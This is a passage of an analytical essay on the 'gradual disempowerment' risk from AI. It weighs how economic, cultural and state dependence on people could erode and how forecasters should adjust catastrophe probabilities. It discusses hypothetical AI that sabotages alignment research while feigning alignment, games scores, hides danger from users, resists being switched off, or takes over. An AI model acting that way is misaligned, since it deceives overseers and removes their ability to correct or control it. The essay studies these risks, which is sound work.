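History supports part of this view. Duvenaud repeated an account by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, in which eighteenth-century Prussia began educating its people because armies with muskets needed large numbers of trained men. The elite disliked the change but could not risk falling behind. If military competition pushed rulers to invest in their people, a different kind of competition could make them stop. Wiblin doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to make a government strip its citizens of their rights.

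Peasants, however, were indispensable for thousands of years and mostly had no political influence. Their rulers' dependence on them gave them some minimal protection, since a lord who starved all his peasants would soon have had no food. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The historical record therefore gives more support to the fear that people would lose this protection than to the idea that their usefulness gives them a say.

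### Why repairing one system may not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that failures in different systems would be mutually reinforcing, which would make it harder to use a healthy system to repair a failing one. If wages collapsed, for example, voters could have the government tax AI companies and share out the money. But the same companies, they argue, would be using their growing wealth to influence both the government and public opinion, and success there would make them richer still.

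*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper about AI's influence on culture, says the spiral starts in culture, because people use the values they get from it to govern the economy and the state. Distorted values then lead to bad politics, bad regulation and faster adoption of AI. Its evidence is that recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections, though researchers still dispute how large those effects are. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the trouble can start in culture, the economy or the state.

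Even a successful fix in one system can shift the burden to another. Suppose AI systems have taken nearly all the jobs and the government pays everyone a generous basic income. This solves the income problem, but people now depend on the state for everything they used to earn. Those who disliked the government could once live on wages from a private employer, but they no longer have that independence. Meanwhile, the state has lost its practical reasons to keep them content, so they depend on it for protection just as it has become less reliable.

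Duvenaud also expects the payment itself to help bring about the loss of political freedom. When people produce wealth, one person can get richer without making anyone else poorer, but when everyone lives on shares of a pot they can't enlarge by working, each group does best by campaigning for a bigger share. People without jobs would have plenty of time to campaign. He thinks governments would find the constant agitation intolerable and restrict it, since they would have no economic reason to leave people free.

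Norway's state took on the job of sharing out oil wealth and has done it well for decades. Burden shifting leads to disaster only if the system that takes over the burden is failing too. The argument therefore depends on AI weakening the economy, culture and the state at roughly the same time, before one that still works can make up for the others.

### No conspiracy and no one in charge

None of these mechanisms requires AI systems to seek power together. Companies automate because their competitors do, and ministries do so because their existing processes are slow and expensive.

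The economist Tyler Cowen objected that AI systems in China and America were unlikely to collude against humanity and far more likely to keep each other in check. Mowshowitz replied that the paper doesn't depend on collusion, and that checks and balances among AI systems would do little for people, just as those among humans do little for monkeys. He thinks competition among the systems would make things worse for people, because no single system could then decide to spare them.

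Gradual disempowerment is a separate risk from power concentration only if the people at the top lose control too. Duvenaud compares them to British monarchs, who kept the throne while Parliament and the press gradually took over the real decisions. He expects competition to constrain whichever party is in office so tightly that it has to disempower the population, and he doesn't particularly fear one party entrenching itself. A state that didn't need its citizens would frighten him whether a person or a machine ran it. Critics reply that owners and rulers would still have the formal power to change course, and would use it.

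### Mowshowitz's stronger version

Mowshowitz says he is in "violent super-agreement" with the paper and thinks its conclusion doesn't need all six claims. He divides the problem into two phases. In the first, humanity has to align AI systems and prevent catastrophic misuse. If it succeeds, it enters a second phase, in which AI systems are better than people at practically everything and people somehow have to stay in control. By default, he expects gradual disempowerment in that phase, even if every AI system does what its user and developer want, and he doubts that humans would survive it for long.

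To explain why, he adds a seventh claim, that people will increasingly set up AI systems to act on their own because an AI that has to wait for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. Someone who wants a company to make as much money as possible does best by giving an AI that goal and not interfering, and a more cautious rival loses business. People hand over control one sensible decision at a time, without the systems ever having to disobey or misunderstand anyone.

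On this version, gradual disempowerment happens mainly in futures that have already avoided the older dangers, so it would add a great deal to most estimates. Mowshowitz gives no figure, but a baseline outcome presumably happens at least half the time. For the forecaster who gave AI catastrophe a 17% chance, adding half of the remaining 83% would bring the total to 58.5%. Davidson guessed that such futures had a 1.5% chance.

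### How much the six claims establish

The case for treating gradual disempowerment as separate from takeover rests on the claims that implicit alignment exists, that automation removes it, and that AI pursues bad incentives more effectively. None of these claims involves a power-seeking AI system. If they are true, people can lose influence without a takeover.

Implicit alignment fades almost by definition as systems stop relying on people, but it doesn't follow that explicit control fades too, because an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. The argument needs a further premise, that formal rights last only while people can back them up by striking, rebelling or otherwise refusing to cooperate. Mowshowitz supplies this premise, and the history of strikes and revolutions gives it some support, but the Norwegian case suggests that good institutions can last a long time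 when a government has less need of its people's work.

The same claims do much less to distinguish the scenario from power concentration. A state that no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers may still obey its president, and a company without workers may still obey its owner. Only the sixth claim is about humans in general losing influence, and it doesn't explain how the most powerful ones would lose theirs. Mowshowitz tries to explain this with his seventh claim, which is plausible for competitive markets. It is much less clear whether it also holds for a dictator or a monopolist with no serious rivals.

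Kulveit and colleagues offer little argument for their claim that today's systems are fairly aligned with human preferences. Mowshowitz considers the claim generous, since governments and markets often serve people badly and can keep doing so because there is so much wealth to waste. The argument doesn't need this claim, because people whom the systems already serve badly can still be served worse. The systems clearly depend on each other, but the same connections that let a distorted economy corrupt a state also let a healthy state repair an economy.

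The largest leap is in the sixth claim, which goes from badly aligned systems to permanent helplessness and then to catastrophe. The paper's mechanisms explain why people might lose influence better than they explain why people could never recover it or why a rich civilization would let them starve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people could never recover their influence.

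Duvenaud answers the second question, though he calls this part of the story fuzzy. He expects life to be comfortable at first, perhaps for a long time. Eventually the machine economy grows so large that land or energy becomes scarce again, and one family's acre could support millions of digital minds. People may come to see the family's use of it as selfish, much as some people now defend property taxes because they push older owners out of houses larger than they need. Wiblin objected that Earth is a tiny part of the resources available in space, so humans could surely keep it by agreement. Duvenaud asked who could make such a promise on everyone's behalf. Monkeys living beside a growing city are safe if a single government protects their forest, but not if each new neighbor can take a little more of it. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not keep collecting some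 small income forever.

The paper describes mechanisms but gives no probability. It calls the risk "substantial" and says the drift would "likely" end in disempowerment, words that readers could reasonably translate into very different numbers. In 2025 Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would turn the claims into questions forecasters could answer. Duvenaud says the difficulty is defining what it means for a group of people to want something and be unable to get it.

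His own 70–80% estimate of doom covers every route to a bad outcome and depends heavily on what he values. He said it would probably be only 5% or 10% if he thought a future shaped by unrestrained competition was worth having.

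## The view that it is misalignment or power concentration under another name

Mowshowitz, in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, expects humanity to lose control by default, while Davidson mostly expects a few rich and powerful people to stay in charge. Davidson wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* after a couple of days with the paper and labeled it "very rough", but it contains a test for whether the scenario is a separate risk and a guess at how much probability is left over if it mostly isn't.

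### Three conditions

Davidson has not heard of any gradual disempowerment scenario that meets all three of these conditions. The scenario must not depend crucially on misaligned AI. It must end with all humans losing power, not just most of them. And it must be about as plausible as the risks from power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup.

Davidson thinks the paper's economic story fails the second condition, because the income that workers lose would go to whoever owns capital. He thinks the story about the state fails it too, because citizens may lose their influence but the people who formally control the government would keep theirs. He calls this "gradual power concentration".

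Davidson's answer on culture is less direct. He argues that even if AI systems produce nearly everything people read and watch, people with money will still decide what is worth producing. He also expects people hooked on manipulative AI to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who use AI well. He grants that an ideology in favor of human extinction could spread more easily once groups no longer need living members to compete, but argues that it would still have to win over people, who have a strong instinct to survive.

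Kulveit replied that culture shapes what the audience wants, so whoever produces most of it also influences demand. He pointed to people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts about American politics. They have almost no economic power, yet they influence what some of the richest people in the world think. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. Ownership helps less than it seems to, because the owners may be shareholders in companies competing for clicks.

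More broadly, Davidson finds the paper too abstract to assess. He wants examples of strong incentives to do things that harm people, such as polluting heavily or no longer growing food, and some analysis of how strong those incentives would be. In the examples he thinks of himself, the incentives seem weaker than the combined force of aligned AI, human wealth and formal political power. His request is fair, since a mechanism that pushes in a bad direction may be too weak to matter.

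Krueger, one of the paper's authors, objected to the third condition. He wrote in a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the condition sets too high a bar, and that the right question is whether the scenario is plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson agreed that his summary needed qualifying and changed "the convincing versions" of gradual disempowerment to "the most convincing versions".

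Krueger is right about the total, because a risk much less likely than a coup still adds its probability to it, even if that risk may deserve less attention. The third condition is useful for deciding what to work on, but only the first two are needed to decide whether an estimate has left something out.

### How much the tenfold guess adds

Davidson guessed that total disempowerment with alignment solved is ten times less likely than the older catastrophes. For the forecaster who gives 10% to takeover and 5% to power concentration, that is 1.5 percentage points if the comparison is with the two risks combined, or between 0.5 and 1 point if it is with either one alone. A forecaster with no "other" category who takes the full 1.5 points from "no catastrophe" raises the total from 15% to 16.5%. So even the best-known skeptical reading of the scenario allows for a small addition, unless the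 forecaster had already set aside some probability for it.

Davidson's ratio doesn't transfer well to other people's estimates. Someone who gives the two older risks 60% would have to add six percentage points for gradual disempowerment, and someone who gives them 1% would add a tenth of a point. But total disempowerment with alignment solved can only happen in futures that escape both older catastrophes. Within those futures, the ratio implies a chance of about 15% for the first person (6 of the remaining 40 points) and about 0.1% for the second (0.1 of the remaining 99). People who disagree about whether AI systems will seize power have no obvious reason to disagree 150-fold about what happens if they don't. Davidson's guess is best read as a summary of his own view. A more useful estimate would give the probability of total disempowerment once both older dangers have passed.

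He did try to imagine such a future. In his story, AI companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer to be flattered. Governments also prefer AI systems that justify whatever they are doing to compete. Some companies deny this even internally, so their own owners and employees don't get honest advice either. A few people insist on truthful AI and keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share is under 1%. If humanity votes on how to use the resources of space, they lose.

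Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. AI systems have to be truthful wherever customers can check their answers, and that honesty might carry over to questions nobody can check. Employees would also have strong reasons to want honest AI for themselves, and companies could use it internally even if they didn't sell it.

It is debatable whether this story meets the first condition. Davidson counts alignment as solved because the companies know how to build honest AI. But many people would call an AI system misaligned if it hid an approaching catastrophe from its user, even if its developer could have built an honest one. By their standard, part of the 1.5 points belongs under misalignment.

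### Misaligned AI that doesn't seek power

Davidson considers gradual disempowerment most distinctive when AI is persistently somewhat misaligned. He would expect badly misaligned AI to seek power, which is the familiar takeover risk, and he thinks the argument for gradual disempowerment would fail if AI were very well aligned. A somewhat misaligned system might, for example, do good work where people can check the results and serve them poorly elsewhere, without ever trying to take control.

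He imagines a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI models for customers. Using somewhat misaligned AI gives a large competitive advantage, so people use it and then adopt beliefs that excuse doing so. They decide that an AI is entitled to pursue its own projects, even ones they consider worthless. They say they don't care what happens in twenty years. Some become successionists, who think it is fine or even good for AI to replace humanity. Companies respond by selling AI that plays down the danger.

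More cautious people dislike the AI business and start fewer companies in it, so their share of the economy shrinks. Those who do take part tend to change their beliefs to match. Eventually nobody can compete without superintelligent AI that returns a tiny amount of value to its owner and diverts more than 99% to its own ends. People may remain alive and comfortable, but they have lost nearly everything the future could have given them.

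Davidson thinks this is coherent, but he doubts that culture would change so drastically. He says radical changes in the past often came about because an older generation died off, and he doesn't expect that to happen here. A commenter on his post pointed out that old people usually lose most of their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the institutions that shape culture. Nearly everyone might lose influence in a similar way if AI took over the work. That weakens Davidson's objection, though retired people keep their votes and savings and often use both to protect their interests.

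He also notes a resemblance to "going out with a whimper", a 2019 scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In that scenario, AI makes society much better at pursuing what it can measure, and people slowly lose the ability to steer towards anything else. Davidson's version assumes somewhat better-aligned AI. A forecaster who had Christiano's scenario in mind may therefore have already counted much of Davidson's.

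### Whether moderate misalignment would last

Davidson is doubtful mainly because people would set these AI systems to work on alignment. Gradual disempowerment takes years, during which millions of superintelligent systems could be doing alignment research at more than a hundred times human speed. If they were aligned enough to make progress, they would help to build better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. The misalignment that the scenario depends on would disappear before it did its damage.

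If the systems made little progress, they might be sabotaging the research while pretending to be aligned. But then they would be seeking power, and the scenario would be a takeover after all. Or they might care only about getting a good score for their work, and not about whether alignment is solved. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this. Their attempts to correct it might produce AI that is truly aligned, or AI that seeks power.

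Davidson describes the two outcomes as "basins of attraction", meaning states that a system tends to move towards and then stay in. On this view, moderately misaligned AI tends to move towards one or the other. But he allows that moderate misalignment might persist, and says that gradual disempowerment is most useful for thinking about worlds where it does, or where people know how to align AI with human interests but choose not to.

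The argument depends heavily on people noticing that the research is going badly. Systems that do well only on work people can check may be especially unhelpful here, because it is very hard to check whether an alignment method will still work on a much more capable AI. Their research could look excellent for years. Davidson himself also mentions that it may become harder to specify what people would want on reflection as AI systems become more intelligent and their activities more complex, so that even millions of good researchers can't keep up.

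Successful research might not be enough either. Krueger wrote that his "true objection" is that he expects extreme trade-offs between safety and performance, or roughly a large alignment tax. If researchers found a method that made AI fully aligned but much slower than a competitor's, companies that adopted it would lose business, so most wouldn't adopt it. The economy would then be full of misaligned AI even though alignment had been solved. Davidson's argument gives good reason to doubt that ignorance alone would keep AI moderately misaligned for decades, but it does much less to rule out competition as the cause.

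### Broad and narrow categories

Whether moderately misaligned AI is a new risk depends on whether a forecaster's existing category is "misalignment", which includes it, or "power-seeking AI", which doesn't. The first condition of Davidson's test excludes anything that depends on misalignment, while the third compares what remains with power-seeking AI. He counts the moderate case as misalignment, but he also says that the standard takeover story assumes power-seeking and that gradual disempowerment offers something "truly distinctive" because it doesn't make that assumption.

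The same problem arises with the human risks. The second condition excludes any power concentration, but the third mentions only AI-enabled coups. If a small elite ended up with all the power because markets and culture drifted that way, that would be power concentration without a coup.

The table shows how much depends on these labels, using invented percentages for two forecasters who have no "other" category. One had estimated the risks of misalignment and power concentration, both broadly defined. The other had estimated only the risks of power-seeking AI and coups, and counted every other future as safe.

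| Future | Probability (%) | Broad categories | Narrow categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI takes over | 8 | Already counted | Already counted |
| Moderately misaligned AI displaces people without seeking power | 2 | Already counted | New |
| A small group seizes power with AI | 3 | Already counted | Already counted |
| Power drifts to a small group without a seizure | 2 | Already counted | New |
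| All humans lose power with alignment solved | 1.5 | New | New |
| **Total before reading the paper** | | **15** | **11** |
| **Total after reading the paper** | | **16.5** | **16.5** |

The two forecasters end up with the same beliefs about the future. Yet the first, who added 1.5 points, could reasonably call gradual disempowerment mostly a relabeling, and the second, who added 5.5, could as reasonably say that the paper had revealed a serious omission. Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with abrupt takeover, so they are writing mainly for readers like the second.

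Published probabilities often don't show whether a forecaster mainly expects power concentration or loss of human control. One commenter on the paper's announcement gave about 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy combined, and about 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI after precautions. Someone who agrees with Davidson could accept both figures and assign nearly all of the 40% to power concentration, while Mowshowitz could accept them and assign most of it to a world where no human is in control.

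Krueger also objected to the first condition. He called reliance on misalignment an "extremely weak condition", because he thinks current AI systems are already misaligned and that the dynamics of gradual disempowerment are already visible in the race to build AI. If all existing AI is misaligned, almost any story about the near future involves misaligned AI, so we learn little from the fact that this one does. But Davidson's condition was that the scenario must not rely *crucially* on misalignment, and a story can include misaligned AI without depending on it. The test is whether people would keep their influence if the same AI systems were aligned, and we can't settle that by pointing out that current systems are misaligned.

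The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a separate objection to the term "gradual disempowerment". He thinks people will misuse it to justify safety work that won't help with much more powerful systems. This objection doesn't affect how likely the scenario is.

### The argument that only the last step is new

Another commenter on the announcement argued that corporations and bureaucracies were taking power away from ordinary people long before AI, and that people benefited even though these institutions were never well aligned with them. A government that pursues economic growth and ignores inequality may make most people better off for a long time, until growth no longer serves the public good. On this view, gradual disempowerment continues that trend and differs from it only at the end, when AI removes the last humans from decision-making. That last step requires AI that is misaligned with human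 goals or that people can't correct, so it is a traditional alignment failure.

One of the paper's authors replied that the need for staff has limited these institutions, and that AI removes this limit. The commenter largely accepted this, but still thought that if an institution no longer had this limit, the result would look much like an ordinary loss of control to AI.

The commenter's argument works for only some versions of the story. In the invented country, the ministry's AI systems did what the ministry asked. If officials could still have switched the systems off, and the systems would have let them, then no AI was misaligned with its operator. The ministry had stopped serving the public, and the AI allowed it to do so without public cooperation. If the systems would instead have found a way to stay on, the last step was a traditional alignment failure, and the forecaster should count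 it as one.

A familiar process with one new step can lead to an unfamiliar outcome. People may have fared tolerably under poorly aligned institutions because those institutions depended on them. If so, ending that dependence could be catastrophic. A forecaster who concluded from the long history of unresponsive bureaucracies that people usually cope would mistake many futures without that dependence for safe ones.

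### What falls outside both categories

Misalignment and power concentration can occur together or both be absent, because misalignment is a cause of catastrophe and power concentration is an outcome. They occur together when, for example, a dictator relies on AI that isn't quite loyal. But an AI system may also do what its operator wants in a world where no person or small group is in control, in which case neither is present.

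Krueger's example is a leader who accepts a bargain to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which an AI takes over the leader's domain and "does as it pleases". Accepting gives a leader a short-term advantage, so others have to make similar bargains to keep up. After a century, no human is in charge, and no AI has deceived or disobeyed anyone. Davidson replied that this still seems to involve misalignment, since the leader could have handed control to an AI that represented their interests. Krueger disagreed, arguing that people face real trade-offs and often choose selfish, short-term goals.

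Davidson is right that an AI that shared the leader's values would keep serving them after the handover. But the leader knew what would happen and agreed to it, whereas in the usual story a developer discovers too late what goals the AI has. Krueger also worries that people might deliberately build power-seeking AI and hand power to it, even if they knew how to build AI that doesn't seek power. A forecaster who thought of takeover only as an accident would miss this possibility.

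Some catastrophes also don't count as misalignment, power concentration, or gradual disempowerment. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, compares AI to a button that pays a million dollars per press but has a 1% chance each time of destroying the world. The button does what the person pressing it expects, but after 69 presses there is about a 50% chance that the world has been destroyed, without a misaligned AI or a dictator. A careful forecaster would put at least some of the risk of such catastrophes under "other".

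There is a different gap if the elite that keeps power is large. If 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, owned nearly all the capital and everyone else had lost all influence, Davidson's second condition would not be met, because some humans would still have power. But 80 million people are hardly a small group, and an estimate of the risk of rule by a few hundred would not have included this outcome. Whether it would count as an existential catastrophe probably depends on how the 80 million treat everyone else.

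A broad enough definition of misalignment would close all these gaps. By the more demanding of Kulveit's two standards of alignment, any future in which AI leads to disaster involves misalignment, including the leaders' bargain and the button. But few people who have estimated the risk of misalignment meant anything so broad. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who is also skeptical of the scenario, uses a much narrower standard when he argues that humans would probably keep control if AI systems reliably did what their designers intended at little extra cost. By that narrower standard, misalignment and power concentration don't cover every case, and Davidson's tenfold guess is an estimate of how small the remainder is.

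## The view that it makes the older risks more likely

Suppose Davidson is right that there are very few futures in which alignment is solved but every human loses power. Gradual disempowerment could still raise the total a good deal by making takeover and power concentration more likely than a forecaster had thought. In the sum N − C + R, N would be close to zero and nearly all of the change would come from R.

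One of the paper's authors leans toward this view. Replying to a critic under the paper's announcement, this author said that a large part of the reason to care about gradual disempowerment is its effect on takeover risk, and compared this to the effect of race dynamics, only more general. The author also conceded that the paper doesn't develop the link much and that the other authors might not agree, so the argument has to be pieced together from several places.

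### A society that is easier to take over

When AI companies race, each spends less time on safety because its rivals won't wait. This makes it more likely that some company will release a system that tries to seize power, though the race itself is not a takeover. Gradual disempowerment extends the same pressure to every bank, ministry and army that has to keep up with a competitor. They hand work to AI systems sooner than they would like, so any system that turns out to seek power may already be running something important.

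Davidson accepts this much in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he says he is far more sympathetic to the paper if alignment isn't solved, because competition then pushes people to rely on misaligned AI, and the things he trusts to keep people in charge become much weaker. He told Krueger that he does "buy it", though he would rather call it "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI" than an interplay between economy, culture and state.

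Competition explains why misaligned systems would end up in important positions, but not why people couldn't remove them. The most useful source on the second question is *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, an essay on how complex systems fail. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a threat damages the ability to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, which makes its next crime safer to commit. The essay divides the ability to respond into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), coordination, and implementation.

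In the invented country, officials no longer understood their own systems, companies couldn't overrule theirs by acting alone, and few people could still refuse an order or switch anything off. An AI system that attempted a takeover would therefore meet less resistance, even though nobody had made these changes to prepare for one.

One threat can leave a system too weak to survive another. HIV, for example, destroys the immune system, and the patient then dies of an infection that a healthy person would have survived. Jedlička describes a similar scenario in which AI gradually erodes economic and political systems until they have too little resilience left to avoid collapse.

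*Disempowerment spirals* acknowledges that it has no tight argument that most existential risks work like this, and how much the mechanism raises the risk of takeover depends on the kind of takeover. One reader compared AI takeover to the European conquest of the Americas, where colonization took centuries but the decisive defeats were quick because one side had far better technology. An AI system with that sort of advantage could defeat a well-functioning society about as easily as a weakened one. The same reader noted that the conquerors had many local allies, so the condition of the societies they attacked did matter to some extent. The increase in risk should be largest when AI systems are strong enough to attempt a takeover but a well-organized human response might stop them.

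### When nobody needs the people

Losing influence could also make misalignment more harmful without making it more common. Under Davidson's post, someone who agreed with the comment about economically indispensable people added that even terribly misaligned governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. In this sense, the commenter wrote, "we already survive misaligned superintelligence on a regular basis". A government is far more capable than any individual and may have quite different goals from its citizens, but it needs their labor.

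The claim is about the chance of catastrophe given misalignment. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of seriously misaligned AI in wide use at 40% and the chance of catastrophe in that case at 25%, which makes 10% overall. The 25% is the average of two cases the forecaster considers equally likely. If the economy still needs people, the chance that misaligned AI leads to catastrophe is 10%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 40%.

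After reading about gradual disempowerment, they think it 75% likely that the economy will no longer need people. The chance of catastrophe given misalignment becomes

0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%,

and the overall figure rises from 10% to 13%. The forecaster hasn't changed their mind about how hard alignment is, or about how dangerous misaligned AI is in either case. In general, if m is the chance of serious misalignment, d the chance that the economy stops needing people, and h and l the chances of catastrophe without and with that need, then

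rise in risk = m × (change in d) × (h − l).

Here that is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3, or three percentage points.

Under this formula, the rise is zero for someone who thinks that seriously misaligned AI would kill everybody whether or not it needed workers, because h equals l. Someone who gives misalignment only a 4% chance but otherwise agrees with the forecaster gets a rise of 0.3 points. The mechanism raises the estimate most for people who think misalignment is fairly likely but often survivable.

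The remark about governments is weaker evidence about the size of the gap between h and l than it sounds. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's people in under four years while depending on their labor to grow rice, so being needed doesn't guarantee safety. A better comparison would hold the need for workers roughly constant and see what else matters. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what happens to ordinary people once AI can do their jobs, quotes one from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had been under the same autocrats since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was 263 in 1971 and still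 109 in 2010.

Neither ruler had much financial reason to keep the population healthy, but one of them did so anyway. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that a credible threat of revolt pushes autocrats to build welfare states. This fits with Drago and Laine's view that powerful organizations care about people for two reasons. People provide a return through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power by voting or rebelling. It is dangerous for people to stop providing a return, but powerful organizations may still care about them as long as they can affect who stays in power.

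Drago and Laine doubt it would survive. They expect a state with advanced AI to spot nearly every serious threat to its rule, and they think cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. A ruler who has bought off the public can also return to repression later. If they are right, h should be higher than the record of oil states suggests. But their forecast about surveillance and weapons is far less certain than the economic half of their argument.

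### Concentration without a coup

The same loss of usefulness could leave a few people in charge even if none of them seized power. Davidson grants that this differs from a coup, and says the paper's economic argument does "strongly point towards significant concentration of economic power among humans". He considers coups more worrying because they would leave power with even fewer people.

In the process Drago and Laine describe, a company first stops hiring junior staff because AI systems can do their work. As the systems improve, the company lays off the layer above, and then the next, often waiting for a recession or a bad quarter to announce the cuts. Eventually only the top executives are left, and in a few companies the board may replace them too, a step Drago and Laine call their most speculative. Each round of layoffs is legal, but by the end a handful of people make the decisions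 that thousands used to have some say in.

Something similar happens with government revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold when ordinary countries' accounts start to look like those of oil states. That sign would measure the incentive better than its result, since Norway relies heavily on oil and is still a strong democracy. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. A forecaster who accepts this evidence would raise their estimate of the risk of concentrated power more for autocracies and fragile democracies than for established democracies.

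Ordinary regulation can also concentrate wealth. In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Nobody had designed the rules to concentrate wealth, and some of them exist to protect small investors. The response was that this would favor the people who were allowed to invest, but would not give AI systems an advantage over them. That seems right, and it makes this a good example of wealth becoming concentrated without anyone planning it.

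Drago and Laine think the resulting order could be very hard to overturn. Once money buys superhuman labor in any field, a talented outsider cannot outwork people who already have wealth. They draw on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that every large reduction in the past came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. A note added to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, says many readers mistook inequality between people for its main point, when its concern was humanity's collective position and capacity for change. Drago and Laine expect people to control the powerful organizations "at least for a while", and their worst case is human extinction. Their account of the intelligence curse therefore starts with power concentration but may go beyond it.

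The intelligence curse may also make coups more likely, but this is less clear. Drago and Laine note that a plot needs fewer people's cooperation when the army is automated, but also that the army's makers can write permissions into its code, which may be a stronger constraint than custom and loyalty. They leave the net effect open.

### What a list of outcomes leaves out

Gradual disempowerment can add to AI risk by making takeover or power concentration more likely, even if almost all futures end in one of those two. Many forecasters list takeover and power concentration separately, and if they count only how futures end, they may wrongly conclude that gradual disempowerment adds nothing. Similarly, during an HIV epidemic, a table that sorts deaths by final infection would show more pneumonia and tuberculosis but would not list HIV, which caused the increase.

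If an AI system seized the invented country in year thirty, the list would include the takeover but not the decades of automation that made it easy. It would also give one figure for catastrophe from misalignment, without showing how much of it depends on whether the economy still needs people. A forecaster who estimated the risk of power concentration by imagining only coups would be using a sensible category but would put the risk too low. This may be part of why 80,000 Hours finds gradual disempowerment difficult to disentangle from power-seeking AI.

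A forecaster can look for the missing causes by asking what each figure would be if AI never made people unnecessary. In the worked example, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment would then be 4% (10% of 40%). The forecaster's original 10% therefore already included six percentage points that depended on people becoming unnecessary, and the revised 13% includes nine. The forecaster could truthfully say that most of the risk from misalignment depends on people losing economic importance, and that reading the paper added only three points.

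The increases can't simply be added together. People who can no longer strike are easier both to overpower and to neglect, so a forecaster who raises the estimate once for weak resistance and again for lost usefulness may count the same effect twice. Some effects may also cancel out. Davidson expects that if power gradually shifts to fewer people, the remaining leaders will find it easier to coordinate, which could make it harder for AI systems to push them all aside. The net change will probably alter the ratio between the probabilities of takeover and concentration, as the surprise-party case allows, despite reverse Bayesianism's rule against it.

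### Whether the increase is really new

All this counts as added risk only if the earlier estimate assumed too little competition or unemployment. Two people could agree with the forecaster about m, h and l but start with different values of d. The first has always pictured takeover in an economy that AI already runs, so their d was already 100% and their risk 16%, and learning about gradual disempowerment gives them no reason to raise it. The second imagined a system escaping from a laboratory into something like today's economy, so their d was zero and their risk 4%. If the second person comes to share the forecaster's d of 75%, they should more than triple their estimate.

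We have some reason to expect that d was already high. An AI system that could defeat humanity could probably also do most people's jobs, so anybody who imagined such a system could also have imagined mass unemployment. But they may not have considered the years before the takeover, when less capable systems might already have weakened society's ability to respond. This doesn't establish what published estimates included, but the author's comparison with race dynamics is a reason for caution, because a forecaster who had already allowed for reckless competition has covered much of the same ground.

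Greenblatt objects to the middle position for a different reason. He finds it at least somewhat plausible that poor coordination would lead people to race, hand power to misaligned AI and lose it to a power-seeking system. But he denies that the paper describes this threat, and he thinks its proposed remedies would mostly not help. He also doesn't think that an alignment tax implies gradual disempowerment. If a large tax persisted and people didn't pay it, he would expect value drift, in which AI systems' goals move away from the ones people gave them. He doesn't think the paper's account of economies, states and cultures slipping out of human control describes that problem well.

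He has a good case about what the paper contains, since one of its authors admitted that it contains little about takeover. But the total risk doesn't depend on which paper gets the credit. A forecaster with good reasons to raise the probability of takeover by three points should do so, whatever they call the cause. If they had already raised it to allow for the alignment tax, they should check that the three points for gradual disempowerment don't count the effects of the same race twice. The distinction matters more for remedies. Keeping people in their jobs will do little if the danger comes from companies skipping safety work. But if it comes from people no longer being needed, Drago and Laine's proposal to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them addresses the cause directly, at least for as long as such workers can compete.

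## Whether aligning each AI system would prevent it

Greenblatt argued in the discussion under the paper's announcement, before he had read the paper in detail, that people would probably keep control if AI systems reliably did what their designers intended. His argument assumes a small alignment tax and single-single alignment, in which one AI system does what one person or organization intends. One of the paper's authors replied that this was an obvious objection that the paper didn't directly address.

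If Greenblatt is right, alignment failed or cost too much in nearly every future where all humans lose power, and a forecaster with a broad "misalignment" category already covers most of this risk. If he is wrong, people could solve alignment, the problem most AI safety researchers work on, and still lose control, as Mowshowitz expects in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*.

### Asking an AI where things are heading

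Greenblatt argues from self-interest. A shareholder or minister with a loyal and very capable AI will ask it what happens if their organization keeps handing over decisions. If it answers that they will lose all control, they will choose a different arrangement. They needn't care about humanity or make a deal with anyone else to do so. Greenblatt finds it very hard to believe that powerful people would have such advisers and never ask them this.

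Krueger thought that stopping for advice would be ruinous once AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds while people still need hours or weeks to decide. Greenblatt answered that he hadn't meant people would keep making the decisions. They could let AI run everything, because what matters is "who ultimately gets to spend the profits". Shareholders today often know almost nothing about how their companies work but still collect the dividends.

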